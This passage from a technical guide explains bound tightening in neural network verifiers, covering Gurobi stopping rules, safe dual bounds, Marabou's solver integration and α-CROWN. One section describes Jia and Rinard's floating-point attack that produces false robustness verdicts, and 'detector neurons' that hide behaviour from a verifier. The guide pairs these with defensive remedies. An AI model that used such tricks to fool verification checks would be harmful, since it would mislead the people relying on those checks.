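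A K of 48 or 200 is practical in the second hidden layer, even though the solver's worst case would be intractable, because the programs there contain only one layer of ReLUs. In the convolutional network, the verifier bounds the third hidden layer with LPs, using no binary variables, and reserves computation for the output layer. There it raises K until the solver's best solution suggests that the property can be proved.

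A K that works for small input regions may be too high for large ones, because a larger region makes more neurons unstable and widens the bounds of the rest. For one image and a network with six layers of 500 neurons, each program took 1.4 seconds on average at ε = 0.035. At ε = 0.1, close to the point where a counterexample exists, the average was 44.6 seconds and the longest program took 310 seconds.

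Liao and colleagues also ran these programs only on queries that α,β-CROWN left undecided after 10 or 30 seconds, and set K to keep the average time on the smaller networks below about 100 seconds per image. A verifier with a different time limit can measure how long a few programs take in each layer and raise K until the solve time begins to climb steeply.

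## Time limits, early stopping and safe bounds

Even a partial MILP can take minutes for some neurons, so verifiers limit the time for each solver call. A solver that reaches this limit has usually not found the neuron's exact maximum or minimum, but it can still supply a valid bound if the verifier uses the solver's dual bound.

### What a stopped MILP leaves behind

During a maximization, a MILP solver tracks an incumbent, which is the best feasible solution found so far, and a dual bound, which is the highest value it has not yet ruled out. As the search proceeds, the incumbent's value rises and the dual bound falls.

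Suppose the solver stops with an incumbent of 3.1 and a dual bound of 3.8. It has found a point where the neuron's value is 3.1 and proved that the value never exceeds 3.8. The true maximum may lie anywhere between them, so the safe upper bound is 3.8.

If the true maximum is 3.5 and the verifier stores 3.1, the next layer's programs will contain the constraint h ≤ 3.1·δ, which excludes every input that takes the neuron above 3.1. If all the counterexamples are among those inputs, the verifier can "prove" a false property. The mistake is worse near zero. If the incumbent is −0.1 and the dual bound is 0.4, storing the incumbent would make the verifier treat the neuron as inactive and replace its ReLU with zero.

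In a minimization, the incumbent lies above the true minimum and the dual bound lies below it. The documentation of MIPVerify, the verifier by Tjeng and colleagues, includes a Gurobi log of a search for the smallest change per pixel that makes a network label a handwritten 7 as a 9.

| Time | Incumbent | Dual bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.0711 | 0.0000 |
| 20 s | 0.0540 | 0.0060 |
| 35 s | 0.0503 | 0.0294 |
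| 38 s | 0.0461 | 0.0325 |
| 50 s | 0.0461 | 0.0395 |
| 52 s | 0.0461 | 0.0461 |

After 35 seconds, the incumbent was 0.0503, which was too high to be a safe bound because the smallest unsafe change to the image is 0.0461. The dual bound at that moment, 0.0294, was loose but correct. Gurobi found the optimal solution after 38 seconds and took another 14 seconds to prove it was optimal.

According to Gurobi's *Model Attributes*, ObjVal is the value of the current solution and ObjBound is the best known bound on the optimum. The verifier should read ObjBound even when the solver's status is "optimal", because Gurobi gives that status as soon as the two values are close enough. At the default tolerance, a maximization can end as "optimal" with an ObjVal of 3.1 and an ObjBound of 3.1003.

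Sometimes the solver returns no dual bound. Badilla and colleagues mention numerical trouble and time limits that expire before the solver reports a bound. In these cases they use the bound they had already computed without a solver. Running out of memory can have the same effect. According to Gurobi's *Parameter Reference*, exceeding MemLimit causes an error after which no solution information is available, whereas the information is still available after the solver stops at SoftMemLimit or TimeLimit.

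As with any solver result, the verifier also keeps the stored bound if the dual bound is looser.

LPs need more care because they have no search tree and so no separate dual bound that improves during the run. In the forum thread Gurobi's *ObjBound*, a user reports getting an error when reading ObjBound for an LP that had not been solved to proven optimality. If an LP times out, the verifier should keep the earlier bound unless it computes one from the solver's multipliers, as described below.

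### Stopping rules and their parameters

The current Gurobi manual lists several parameters that end a solve early:

| Parameter | The solver stops when | Default |
|---|---|---|
| TimeLimit | The time in seconds is used up | No limit |
| MIPGap | The gap is small relative to the incumbent | 0.0001 |
| MIPGapAbs | The gap is small in absolute terms | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| BestBdStop | The dual bound reaches a chosen value | Off |
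| BestObjStop | The incumbent reaches a chosen value | Off |
| Cutoff | No solution can be as good as a chosen value | Off |

Gurobi can run past TimeLimit because it finishes some computations after the limit expires. Time-limited runs can also give different bounds on a busy machine than on an idle one. All of these bounds are valid, but for repeatable results, a verifier can limit the number of search nodes with NodeLimit instead.

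MIPGap is the distance between the incumbent and the dual bound, divided by the absolute value of the incumbent. For an incumbent of 3.1 and a dual bound of 3.8, it is about 23%. This measure works poorly for per-neuron programs. When the incumbent is close to zero, a tiny distance gives a large gap, so the solver continues long after the bound is tight enough. If the incumbent and the dual bound have opposite signs, finding a better incumbent can increase the gap. With a dual bound of 1, for example, improving the incumbent from −2 to −0.5 raises the gap from 150% to 300%. MIPGapAbs avoids these problems because it limits the distance itself. A setting of 0.01 stops the solver when the bound is at most 0.01 looser than the optimum, whatever the neuron's scale.

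Gurobi's BestBdStop parameter implements the sign test described earlier. When it is set to zero, Gurobi stops a maximization once it proves the neuron inactive, and a minimization once it proves the neuron active. The Gurobi forum answer *Using BestBdStop on model* covers the minimization case. In the worked example b = 2h₁ + h₂ with a bias of −4.5, the solver can stop after one split.

Gurobi advises including a small tolerance in the chosen value, because rounding could otherwise prevent the stop. However, a minimization that stops at a bound of −0.000001 has not proved the neuron active, so the verifier should check the sign of the returned bound rather than infer it from the reason for stopping.

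Maximizing a neuron's pre-activation with a cutoff of 0 can also show that the neuron is inactive. If the solver stops with the status CUTOFF, the maximum is below zero. Otherwise it continues to the optimum, unless another limit stops it.

BestObjStop covers the opposite case, in which the program cannot stabilize the neuron. Once a maximization has a positive incumbent, its final bound must also be positive, so the program can't show that the neuron is inactive and the solver can stop. This doesn't prove that the neuron is ever active, because the incumbent of a partial MILP may contain ReLU outputs that the real network cannot produce.

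Stopping at that moment, like skipping programs based on concrete inputs, leaves the verifier with a looser bound, which enlarges the neuron's triangle in later programs. As a compromise, the verifier can shorten the remaining time once the solve can no longer establish the neuron's sign. In Gurobi, it can do this by changing TimeLimit during the solve.

The verifier uses only the dual bound, so it gains little from time the solver spends improving incumbents. Setting Gurobi's MIPFocus parameter to 3 makes the solver focus on the bound, and is worth testing on a few programs from each layer.

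### Choosing a limit

Published settings differ by orders of magnitude:

| Source | Limit per program |
|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, MNIST networks | 1 s for the highest-ranked neurons |
| MIPVerify, documented default | 20 s |
| Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues | 30 s |
| Badilla and colleagues | 1 hour |
| Liao and colleagues | Varies, with MIPGap from 0.001 to 0.1 |

Badilla and colleagues could reasonably allow an hour per bound because they were studying how tight the bounds could become. Liao and colleagues choose the optimality gap and the time limit according to how much the bound has improved and whether the neuron could still become stable. For an incumbent of 3.1, their smallest gap would leave the dual bound within about 0.003 of the incumbent, and their largest within 0.31.

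They increase the number of binary variables for the output layer of their convolutional network until the minimization's incumbent is around 0.1, but only a dual bound above zero proves the property.

The worst-case time for a whole query is easy to calculate. Suppose 400 neurons are unstable and each needs two programs with a limit of 2 seconds, and the verifier runs 8 single-threaded programs at once:

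400 × 2 × 2 s ÷ 8 = 200 s.

With MIPVerify's default of 20 seconds per program, the same query could take 2,000 seconds, and with an hour per program it could take 100 hours. Liao and colleagues give 300 seconds as the typical limit for an entire query in VNN-COMP. Even the 2-second setting could use two thirds of that limit before the search begins.

The verifier can also calculate the time limit per program from a limit on the total time. If computing the bounds may take at most 60 seconds, the limit is 60 × 8 ÷ 800 = 0.6 seconds per program.

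The actual time is often shorter because many programs finish early. If half of the 800 programs determine their neuron's sign in 0.5 seconds and the rest use the full 2 seconds, the total falls to 125 seconds. The verifier can recalculate the limit after each layer and give the saved time to the harder programs in deeper layers.

Dividing the neurons among layers can also add waiting time. If the 400 neurons are spread evenly over eight layers, each layer has 100 programs, which fill 12.5 rounds of eight. The last round is only half full, so each layer takes up to 26 seconds instead of 25, and the total rises to 208 seconds. Building the models and overrunning the time limit add a little more.

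The calculation assumes one thread per program. By default, Gurobi uses about as many threads as the machine has virtual processors, up to 32. Eight programs running at once with that default would compete for the same cores, so the verifier should set Threads to 1.

### Why a finished program can still be wrong

The discussion so far has assumed that the dual bound is exact, but the solver uses floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, and allows small errors.

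Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* describes two such tolerances. A constraint counts as satisfied if it is violated by no more than FeasibilityTol (10⁻⁶ by default). An integer variable's value counts as integral if it is within IntFeasTol (10⁻⁵ by default) of an integer.

Large big-M coefficients magnify the second error. Suppose a neuron's stored upper bound is 1,000 and the solver sets δ to 0.00001, treating it as zero. The constraint h ≤ 1,000·δ then allows an output of 0.01 from a ReLU that should be off. With an upper bound of 4, the same error allows only 0.00004. Tight bounds therefore make the encoding more accurate as well as faster to solve.

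Accepting such points enlarges the feasible region, which on its own loosens a neuron's bounds but keeps them valid. It can also produce a false counterexample, which the verifier can detect by running the network on that input.

Errors in the other direction are more dangerous because they can make a bound too tight. An LP solver stops when no variable can improve the objective by more than a tolerance per unit of change, again 10⁻⁶ by default. If one variable can still move by 1,000, the true maximum may be 0.001 above the reported one. Rounding adds errors in either direction. A neuron with a reported upper bound of −0.0005 might then reach 0.0005, even though the verifier has replaced its ReLU with zero. The effect on the output is usually tiny, but it can change the verdict if the output's margin is equally small.

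Gurobi recommends keeping a model's coefficients between 10⁻³ and 10⁶, with no more than six orders of magnitude between the smallest and largest. It also recommends replacing big-M constraints that have a large M with indicator constraints, which enforce a constraint only when a binary variable has a given value. Verification models can easily fall outside these limits. In the MIPVerify log above, the coefficients range from 0.00002 to 800, more than seven orders of magnitude.

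Two Gurobi settings reduce the errors. With IntegralityFocus set to 1, the solver tries to avoid solutions that exploit the integer tolerance, which slows it down modestly. Higher values of NumericFocus make it check intermediate results more carefully. Neither setting guarantees a correct bound.

### False robustness verdicts

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that these errors can produce false verdicts from a complete verifier. They used MIPVerify with Gurobi on two small convolutional networks trained to be robust, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. For each dataset they took 32 images that MIPVerify had proved robust, and attacked each in three steps:

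1. Darken the image until the verifier only just finds it robust. A further change in brightness of less than one part in ten million would typically reverse the verdict.
2. Use the verifier to find the input in the allowed box where the correct label has the smallest lead.
3. Add random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per step to this input, keep those that reduce the lead, and repeat up to 1,000 times. The input must stay inside the box.

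An attack succeeded if the network misclassified the final input even though the verifier had ruled this out. Jia and Rinard tested five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch, which should all give the same result but round differently.

| Implementation | MNIST successes, of 32 | CIFAR-10 successes, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
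| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

Of the 320 attacks, 82 succeeded. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but less accurate, accounts for 32 of these successes. In 18 cases the third step was unnecessary because the implementation already misclassified the input the verifier returned.

Jia and Rinard deliberately moved each image to the edge of what the verifier could prove. Few natural images lie that close to the edge, so the 82 successes don't mean that a quarter of ordinary verdicts are wrong. But the attack required no change to the network, so anyone who can choose the input could use it.

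Incomplete verifiers have some protection because their looser bounds leave a margin. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones. To get a wrong result from CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to design a network whose last hidden neuron has the largest bias for which it should never become active. The network's output depends on whether that neuron does become active. CROWN verified the network as robust, but all five implementations misclassified some input in the box.

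A network can also be designed to contain hidden behaviour. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes "detector neurons" whose value depends on the precision or order of the computation. The paper uses a method published by Zombori and colleagues in 2021 to insert them, and this method works for any network. The detector can trigger arbitrary behaviour in one computing environment and remain inactive in another.

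For example, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 is 1 in double precision. Computed from left to right in single precision, it is 0, because single precision can't represent 16,777,217 and rounds it down. Subtracting the two large numbers first gives 1 again. A verifier that computes in double precision would therefore analyse a different network from the one running in single precision.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to widen every solver bound slightly, for example from 3.8 to 3.8001, and treat a neuron as stable only if its whole range is at least that same margin away from zero. The verifier can also require a minimum lead for the correct label, or verify a slightly larger ε than it reports. These measures take almost no time, but Jia and Rinard warn that they guarantee nothing. Their random search overcame a lead of up to 0.00032, which is 320 times Gurobi's default feasibility tolerance.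 A hostile designer can also scale a network's outputs until rounding errors exceed any fixed margin.

A rigorous alternative is to recompute the bound from the LP's dual solution, which assigns a multiplier to each constraint. Any nonnegative multipliers for the "≤" constraints give a valid upper bound, so inaccurate multipliers only make the bound looser. Jia and Rinard point to a 2004 paper by Neumaier and Shcherbina on safe bounds of this kind.

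In the worked example, the LP maximizes 2h₁ + h₂ subject to

h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1.

Multiplying the constraints by 2 and 1 and adding them gives the LP's bound of 5, as before. Now suppose the solver returns multipliers of 2 and 0.999. The same calculation gives

2h₁ + 0.999h₂ ≤ 1.4995x₁ + 0.5005x₂ + 2.999 ≤ 4.999.

The value 4.999 is not a valid upper bound, because the LP's maximum is 5. The left side is missing 0.001h₂, and h₂ is at most 2, so adding 0.002 gives a valid bound of 5.001, which is only slightly loose. The verifier must also round each step upwards so that rounding errors can't make the bound too low.

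This correction needs finite bounds on every variable, which the verifier already has. It also works for an LP that has timed out, provided the solver returns some multipliers. A MILP requires more work, because the verifier must correct the bound for every branch that the solver closed and take the loosest corrected bound as the overall bound.

Exact arithmetic would remove the solver's rounding errors, but Jia and Rinard expected it to be too slow for networks. They also pointed out that the verifier would have to compute the big-M coefficients exactly, and that the result would hold only for a network that also runs in exact arithmetic. They suggested restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes instead. If the product of the two step sizes is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding each result to the nearest multiple of that product recovers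 the exact value.

A verifier can also write out a proof that a small, separate program checks in exact arithmetic, as Marabou can for some queries. Users then have to trust the checker but not the solver.

Corrected bounds and checked proofs hold for the network as a mathematical function. They do not cover rounding errors in the software that runs it, which detector neurons rely on. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend that verifiers state which implementations their results apply to. A margin and the tests below are a reasonable minimum for a network from a trusted source, but if the source is untrusted, the verifier must also model the arithmetic of the deployed version.

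### Common faults and how to test for them

The most useful general test is to run the network on sampled inputs and check whether any neuron's value falls outside its stored bounds. A violation larger than rounding error proves that something is wrong, but finding none proves little, since random inputs rarely bring a neuron close to its extremes. Inputs taken from the solver's solutions are better test points because they are where the neuron's value in the program is largest or smallest.

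| Fault | How it shows | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier stores the incumbent as the bound | Upper bounds rise when the time limit is longer | Repeat some programs with a longer limit; upper bounds from the dual bound should fall or stay the same |
| The solver returns no dual bound | Infinite or missing values, or an error | Check each result before storing it, and keep the earlier bound |
| The program has a wrong sign, weight or layer | A lower bound exceeds an upper bound, or sampled values fall outside | Shrink the input box to one point; both bounds must equal the network's value there |
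| Big-M coefficients are too large | Binary variables are close to 0 or 1 but not equal to them, and counterexamples fail when run | Tighten the tolerances, as Gurobi suggests, and see whether the answers change |
| Rounding makes a bound too tight | A sampled value exceeds its bound by a tiny amount | Recompute the bound from the dual solution with safe rounding |
| The deployed network rounds differently | It misclassifies an input that the verifier ruled out | Search near the verifier's worst input using the deployed software |

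## Calling the programs from an SMT-based verifier

After computing a safe bound, the verifier has to pass it to the search. In Marabou 2.0, one component reconstructs the network's layers and tightens the bounds, another translates the constraints for Gurobi, and a third runs the search. The main choice is whether to solve the programs once, before the search begins, or again after each case split.

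### One query from start to finish

In the worked example, the inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], the first-layer ReLU outputs are h₁ and h₂, and a second-layer neuron b = 2h₁ + h₂ − 3 feeds further layers. Marabou stores such a query as numbered variables with bounds, together with linear equations and ReLU constraints.

The query first goes through the preprocessor. Wu and colleagues explain that it adds an auxiliary variable to each piecewise-linear constraint. For a ReLU with input z and output h, this can be s = h − z, the negative part in Fischetti and Jo's encoding. The verifier can then assume that the ReLU is active by setting the upper bound of s to 0, or inactive by setting the upper bound of h to 0. A case split therefore changes only bounds. Adding an equation would force the simplex engine to recompute its whole table, and avoiding this more than halved the engine's running time.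 In *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, Isac (2026) shows the full form of a toy query with two inputs, three ReLUs and one output. It has 12 variables and seven equations, three of which define the auxiliary variables.

The preprocessor also propagates bounds through all the constraints, replaces stable ReLUs with linear constraints, merges variables that are always equal, and removes constants. These steps renumber the variables, so Marabou keeps a map from the old numbers to the new ones.

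Next, the Network-level Reasoner reconstructs the layers from the constraints. It records each layer's weights and which variable stands for which neuron, so that it can later store each new bound under the right variable. If it cannot recognize a layered network in the constraints, Marabou skips all of the reasoner's analyses, including the solver-based ones. This can affect handwritten queries, although Marabou did recover the structure of a hand-encoded job scheduler.

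The reasoner offers seven analyses:

| Analysis | External solver needed |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | No |
| Symbolic bound propagation | No |
| DeepPoly/CROWN (default) | No |
| LP-based tightening | Yes |
| Forward-backward analysis | Yes |
| MILP-based tightening | Yes |
| Iterative propagation | Yes |

For the solver-based analyses, the MILPEncoder class translates Marabou's current constraints into linear and mixed-integer ones, and GurobiWrapper builds the model and calls Gurobi. MILPEncoder can encode a ReLU exactly or relax it. It always relaxes functions that are not piecewise linear, such as the sigmoid, so MILP tightening is not exact for networks that contain them.

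In the example, DeepPoly gives b an upper bound of 2 and the MILP lowers it to 1. Marabou stores the new value as the upper bound of b's variable, and the search uses it from then on.

By default, Marabou now searches with DeepSoI instead of the Reluplex procedure. DeepSoI adds up how far the current assignment violates each ReLU constraint and tries to reduce this total to zero within the linear relaxation. A total of zero means the assignment is a real counterexample. If DeepSoI doesn't reach zero, Marabou splits on the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on the total. Tighter bounds shrink the relaxation, so DeepSoI considers fewer assignments that the network can't produce.

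### Building Marabou with Gurobi

Marabou's README recommends installing it with pip, but Gurobi support requires building from source. The user installs Gurobi and a licence (free for academics), then replaces the usual configuration command with `cmake ../ -DENABLE_GUROBI=ON`.

This build lets Marabou use Gurobi in three ways:

| Use | What Gurobi solves | What runs the search |
|---|---|---|
| Bound tightening | Separate programs for individual neurons | Marabou |
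| DeepSoI | The LPs at each search state | Marabou |
| `--milp` mode | The whole query as one MILP | Gurobi |

In `--milp` mode, Marabou preprocesses the query and tightens its bounds, then passes the whole query to Gurobi without making any case splits. Wu and colleagues added the mode because Gurobi and Marabou's own search tend to do well on different queries. Marabou's Python documentation lists the corresponding option as `solveWithMILP`, which is False by default. This option does not enable MILP tightening, although tightening the bounds beforehand would help by giving Gurobi smaller big-M coefficients.

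The README also recommends the Gurobi build for speed, because Gurobi then replaces Marabou's own simplex engine during the search. If a Gurobi build that also tightens bounds runs faster than standard Marabou, part of the speed-up may therefore come from the faster LP solver. A test of bound tightening should use Gurobi for the search in both versions.

Marabou runs on one thread by default and uses LP or MILP tightening only if the user selects it. The command `Marabou --help` lists the options of the installed version and is a better guide than the online Python documentation, which Isac calls outdated. The timeouts in that documentation apply to a whole query or to one part of a divided query, so the user has to control the time for a single neuron's program separately.

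### Which bounds survive backtracking

A bound computed at the root holds for every input in the query's region. Each subproblem in the search tree covers part of that region, so the bound holds there too, and the verifier can store it once and never has to undo it.

A bound computed after a case split depends on the assumptions made so far. Suppose Marabou assumes that the first ReLU in the example is inactive. Then h₁ = 0 and b = h₂ − 3 ≤ −1, so b's ReLU is also inactive. The bound of −1 holds within that branch, but at x₁ = x₂ = 1 the first ReLU is active and b is 1. If the verifier kept the bound after leaving the branch, it would treat b's ReLU as inactive everywhere and could miss a counterexample near that point.

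Marabou stores variable bounds and ReLU states in data structures that revert automatically when the search backtracks. A Gurobi model kept in memory between calls is not part of these structures, so a verifier that reuses one must also reset the model's bounds and any triangle or big-M coefficients calculated from them. Building a new model for each state is slower but prevents errors from outdated bounds and coefficients.

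A program can also show that a subproblem contains no inputs at all. Suppose the search has assumed that b's ReLU is active, so 2h₁ + h₂ ≥ 3, and then assumes that the first ReLU is inactive. With h₁ = 0 and h₂ ≤ 2, the two assumptions contradict each other. This can show up in two ways:

- The program for a neuron in the next layer contains both assumptions, so Gurobi reports that it is infeasible.
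- The program for b contains only the first layer, so it is still feasible. Its maximum is −1, which is below the lower bound of 0 that the search has assumed for b.

Either result closes the subproblem, even if the program is an LP, because if the relaxation has no feasible points, the exact network has none either. A timeout does not prove infeasibility.

At the root, infeasibility proves the property only if the program includes the condition a counterexample must meet. Without that condition, any input in the box gives a feasible point, so an infeasible result indicates a coding error or a numerical problem.

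An infeasible program is even more useful to a verifier that learns from conflicts, such as NeuralSAT. The contradiction above involves only two assumptions, so the verifier needs to record only that pair, however many other splits the search has made. To do this safely, it must track which assumptions each bound depends on. If the bound h₂ ≤ 2 had come from a program solved under a third assumption, the recorded conflict would have to include that assumption too.

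### How the cost multiplies

Each case split creates two new search states, so a tree with S splits has 2S + 1 states, including the root. If the verifier solves two programs per unstable neuron in every state, it runs the whole tightening step 2S + 1 times.

In the previous section's example, MILPs for 400 unstable neurons took up to 200 seconds with eight programs running at once. If LPs took 10 milliseconds each, the same neurons would need 1 second. Repeating either step in every state would take:

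| Splits | Search states | MILPs, 200 s per state | LPs, 1 s per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 s | 1 s |
| 10 | 21 | 70 minutes | 21 s |
| 100 | 201 | 11 hours | 3.4 minutes |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 4.6 days | 33 minutes |

These totals overestimate the time a real search would take, because each split makes some neurons stable and the remaining programs easier. More than half of the states in such a tree are leaves, where the fewest unstable neurons remain. But even if the average state took a quarter as long, solving MILPs at every state of a tree with 100 splits would take almost three hours. Repeated tightening also reduces the number of splits, but for MILPs the reduction would have to be very large to make up for the solving time.

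If each program contains only the layers before its target neuron, a split in layer k does not change the programs for neurons in layers 1 to k. The verifier can reuse their bounds and solve new programs only for later layers. Adding the split constraint to the earlier programs as well may tighten their bounds. In the toy network, for example, assuming x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 fixed the phase of the other neuron in the same layer.

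A verifier can also limit tightening to states near the top of the tree, where each new bound applies to many later states. Repeating the LPs in the first three levels below the root means solving them in at most 15 states, which would take 15 seconds in the example above. Bound propagation can then compute the bounds in the rest of the tree.

Marabou's parallel modes can also multiply the computation. Split-and-conquer mode divides a query into independent parts, and an initial setting of 4 gives 16 of them. Tightening each part separately takes up to 16 times as much computation as tightening once at the root, but it gives tighter bounds because each part covers fewer cases. In the other parallel mode, every thread solves the same query with a different random seed. Unless the threads share their root bounds, each one repeats the same programs for no benefit.

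Wu and colleagues write that Marabou runs network-level reasoning whenever it reaches a new search state, and they make no exception for solver-based analyses. Someone who turns on LP or MILP tightening should therefore check when it actually runs, for example by logging the calls to Gurobi on a query that needs several splits and separating them from the LPs that DeepSoI solves.

### A test of tightening at the root

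Shmuel and Katz tested solver-based tightening in Marabou at the root only. They replaced Marabou's first DeepPoly pass with this procedure:

1. Run DeepPoly.
2. Choose two or three unstable neurons in one layer.
3. Compute linear constraints that link these neurons.
4. Tighten the bounds with Gurobi LPs that include the new constraints.
5. Repeat until the bounds stop changing, up to ten times.

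After the root, Marabou used DeepPoly as usual. Shmuel and Katz judged that repeating their procedure during the search would take too much computation.

The worked example shows why a constraint that links two neurons can help. The LP's upper bound on 2h₁ + h₂ is 5, but the true maximum is 4. A verifier can bound h₁ + h₂ separately for each of the four combinations of ReLU states. The sum is at most 2 in every case, so h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 is valid for the whole region. The LP already has h₁ ≤ 2, and adding the two inequalities gives 2h₁ + h₂ ≤ 4, so the LP matches the MILP without using a binary variable.

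The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of linked neurons. Shmuel and Katz give each neuron in a constraint a coefficient of −1, 0 or 1, so there are 4 useful combinations for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. They also examine every combination of active and inactive states, so they link at most three neurons at a time.

They ran 344 robustness queries on six MNIST networks, using machines with two cores and 4 GB of memory and a limit of 14,100 seconds per query. The table combines the main results with an appendix comparison in which Marabou solved LPs at the root but added no linking constraints.

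| Network | Queries | DeepPoly only | LPs without added constraints | LPs with a few constraints | LPs with constraints for nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeakyReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| LeakyReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| LeakyReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 26 | 27 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 9 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, bilinear and softmax | 36 | 10 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
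| LeakyReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 194 | 301 | 94 |

LeakyReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small factor instead of setting them to zero. DeepPoly solved 174 queries on the first four networks, which are piecewise linear. The paper gives this number as 156 in one sentence, but the rows add up to 174, and the calculation of the overall total also uses 174.

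Adding a few constraints solved 99 more queries than DeepPoly did, but the gain was uneven across networks. The network with eight layers of 100 neurons accounted for 65 of the 99, while two LeakyReLU networks gained three each and the network with sign and max functions gained none. The benchmark is also narrower than its 344 queries suggest, because 144 of them concern the same image with different networks, amounts of noise or wrong labels.

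Generating constraints for nearly all neurons usually used up the time limit. The exception was the network with bilinear and softmax functions, where this version solved all 36 queries, seven more than the version with a few constraints. The extra constraints therefore helped when there was enough time to compute them, although this version took about 6,500 seconds per query on average, compared with 54 for the version with a few constraints.

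Even the version that needed less computation slowed down easy queries. On all but one of the networks, Marabou with DeepPoly alone was faster on the queries that both versions solved quickly, several dozen in all, because these hardly needed tighter bounds. The overall averages don't show this slowdown. Solved queries took 619 seconds on average with the new method and 751 with DeepPoly, but each average covers only the queries that version solved.

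### Did the LPs or the added constraints help?

The added constraints seem to be responsible for nearly all of the gain, judging by the column for LPs without them. At the root, those LPs solved eight fewer queries in total than DeepPoly. They solved one more on the narrow 14-layer network, nine fewer on the network with sign and max functions, and the same number on the eight-layer network, where the full method did best.

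The LPs do not seem to have added much time either. Without the sign-and-max network, the averages in the paper work out to about 165 seconds per solved query with DeepPoly and 177 with the LPs. Tightening with LPs made little overall difference on these five networks, a poor result for a method meant to speed up the search.

However, the comparison does not isolate the two effects exactly. Shmuel and Katz took the LP-only version from the earlier work on job schedulers, while their own method modifies its forward and backward passes. Their LPs also bound each activation with one upper and one lower line, while the triangle keeps both lower sides. LPs with full triangles might do better, especially on networks that contain only ReLUs, but this benchmark has no such networks. None of the versions used MILPs to tighten bounds.

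Two tests in the appendix help explain the gain. When Shmuel and Katz picked a random layer and random unstable neurons within it, Marabou solved 273 queries instead of 301. Random neurons worked just as well on four of the networks, and the whole difference came from the two that combine ReLUs with other functions. In the second test, they stopped after one round of tightening instead of allowing ten. Marabou still solved 298 queries, and the average time fell from 619 to 451 seconds. One round is therefore a reasonable starting point for tightening at the root, with more added only if it leaves many queries unsolved.

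### Bounds from Gurobi and proof production

Marabou can write a proof when it concludes that a query has no counterexample. According to Isac, the option is `--prove-unsat` and does not work with split-and-conquer mode. The proof follows the search tree. Each leaf lists multipliers for the query's equations, and adding the equations together after multiplying them by these numbers gives a new equation that the variables' bounds cannot satisfy. A checker only has to repeat this arithmetic.

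The contradiction from the earlier example needs only one equation, b = 2h₁ + h₂ − 3. This branch of the search assumes that b ≥ 0 and h₁ ≤ 0. If h₂ ≤ 2 as well, the right side is at most −1, which contradicts b ≥ 0. The limit on h₂ follows from the ReLU and the bounds on its input, so the proof needs a separate step to justify it. Marabou records such steps as lemmas, each with its own multipliers.

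A bound from Gurobi needs the same kind of justification. If Marabou stored h₂ ≤ 2 only because Gurobi had returned it, a checker could not verify the leaf. The proof would then depend on Gurobi's result, which is subject to the rounding errors described in the previous section.

For an LP, the solver's multipliers can in principle provide this justification, with the correction described in the previous section. The proof must also show that each triangle follows from its ReLU and from bounds the checker has already accepted.

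The proof for a MILP needs its own small tree, and the verifier would have to obtain or reconstruct the multipliers for every branch that Gurobi closed. A partial MILP with few binary variables would be much easier to certify than a full one.

Wu and colleagues say that proof production works with only some of Marabou's features, and that parallel solving was one it did not yet support. They do not say whether proof production accepts bounds from Gurobi. Someone who needs a proof should test the exact combination of options on a small query and confirm that the checker accepts the result. If it does not, one option is to use solver-based tightening to find which queries have no counterexample, then rerun those with proofs on and tightening off. The second run may need a much larger search tree, so it is practical only for queries that Marabou can also solve without the tighter bounds.

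## Solver programs compared with GPU bound propagation

Marabou can call Gurobi for tighter bounds, but α,β-CROWN mainly computes bounds on a GPU without a solver. It starts from CROWN's linear bounds and tightens them with gradient steps. The tightened bounds approach the LP bound, and the GPU can work on many neurons and subproblems at once. MILPs can give tighter bounds than LPs or bound propagation, so some verifiers combine MILPs with a GPU search.

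### α-CROWN: adjusting the slopes

For an unstable ReLU with input z and output h, CROWN can use the lower bound h ≥ αz with any slope α between 0 and 1. *Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced a fast gradient-based procedure, later known as α-CROWN, for tightening such bounds on parallel hardware.

The earlier example with the target c = h₁ − h₂ shows how it works. A single input x lies in [−1, 1], and both hidden neurons have pre-activation value x. The lower line for h₁ and the upper line for h₂ give

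c ≥ αx − (x + 1)/2 = (α − 1/2)x − 1/2.

The smallest value of the right side over the input range is −|α − 1/2| − 1/2. DeepPoly has to choose α = 0 or α = 1, and gets −1 either way. Gradient steps of size 0.25, starting from α = 1, improve the bound:

| α | Line below c | Lower bound on c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x/2 − 1/2 | −1 |
| 0.75 | x/4 − 1/2 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 | −1/2 | −0.5 |

The last bound equals the LP bound. If c had a bias of 0.75, the first step would already prove that c is never negative, so the verifier could stop there.

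Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, apart from rounding errors, so the verifier can stop after any number of steps.

The method suits GPUs because each step consists mostly of matrix multiplications. Software for training neural networks can calculate the gradients automatically, and the GPU can process many target neurons in one batch.

### Why the bound approaches the LP bound

An LP's constraints can be combined with multipliers to get a valid bound, as described in the section on safe bounds. The LP's dual problem is to find the best such bound. If the LP has an optimal solution, this best bound equals its optimal value, a property called strong duality.

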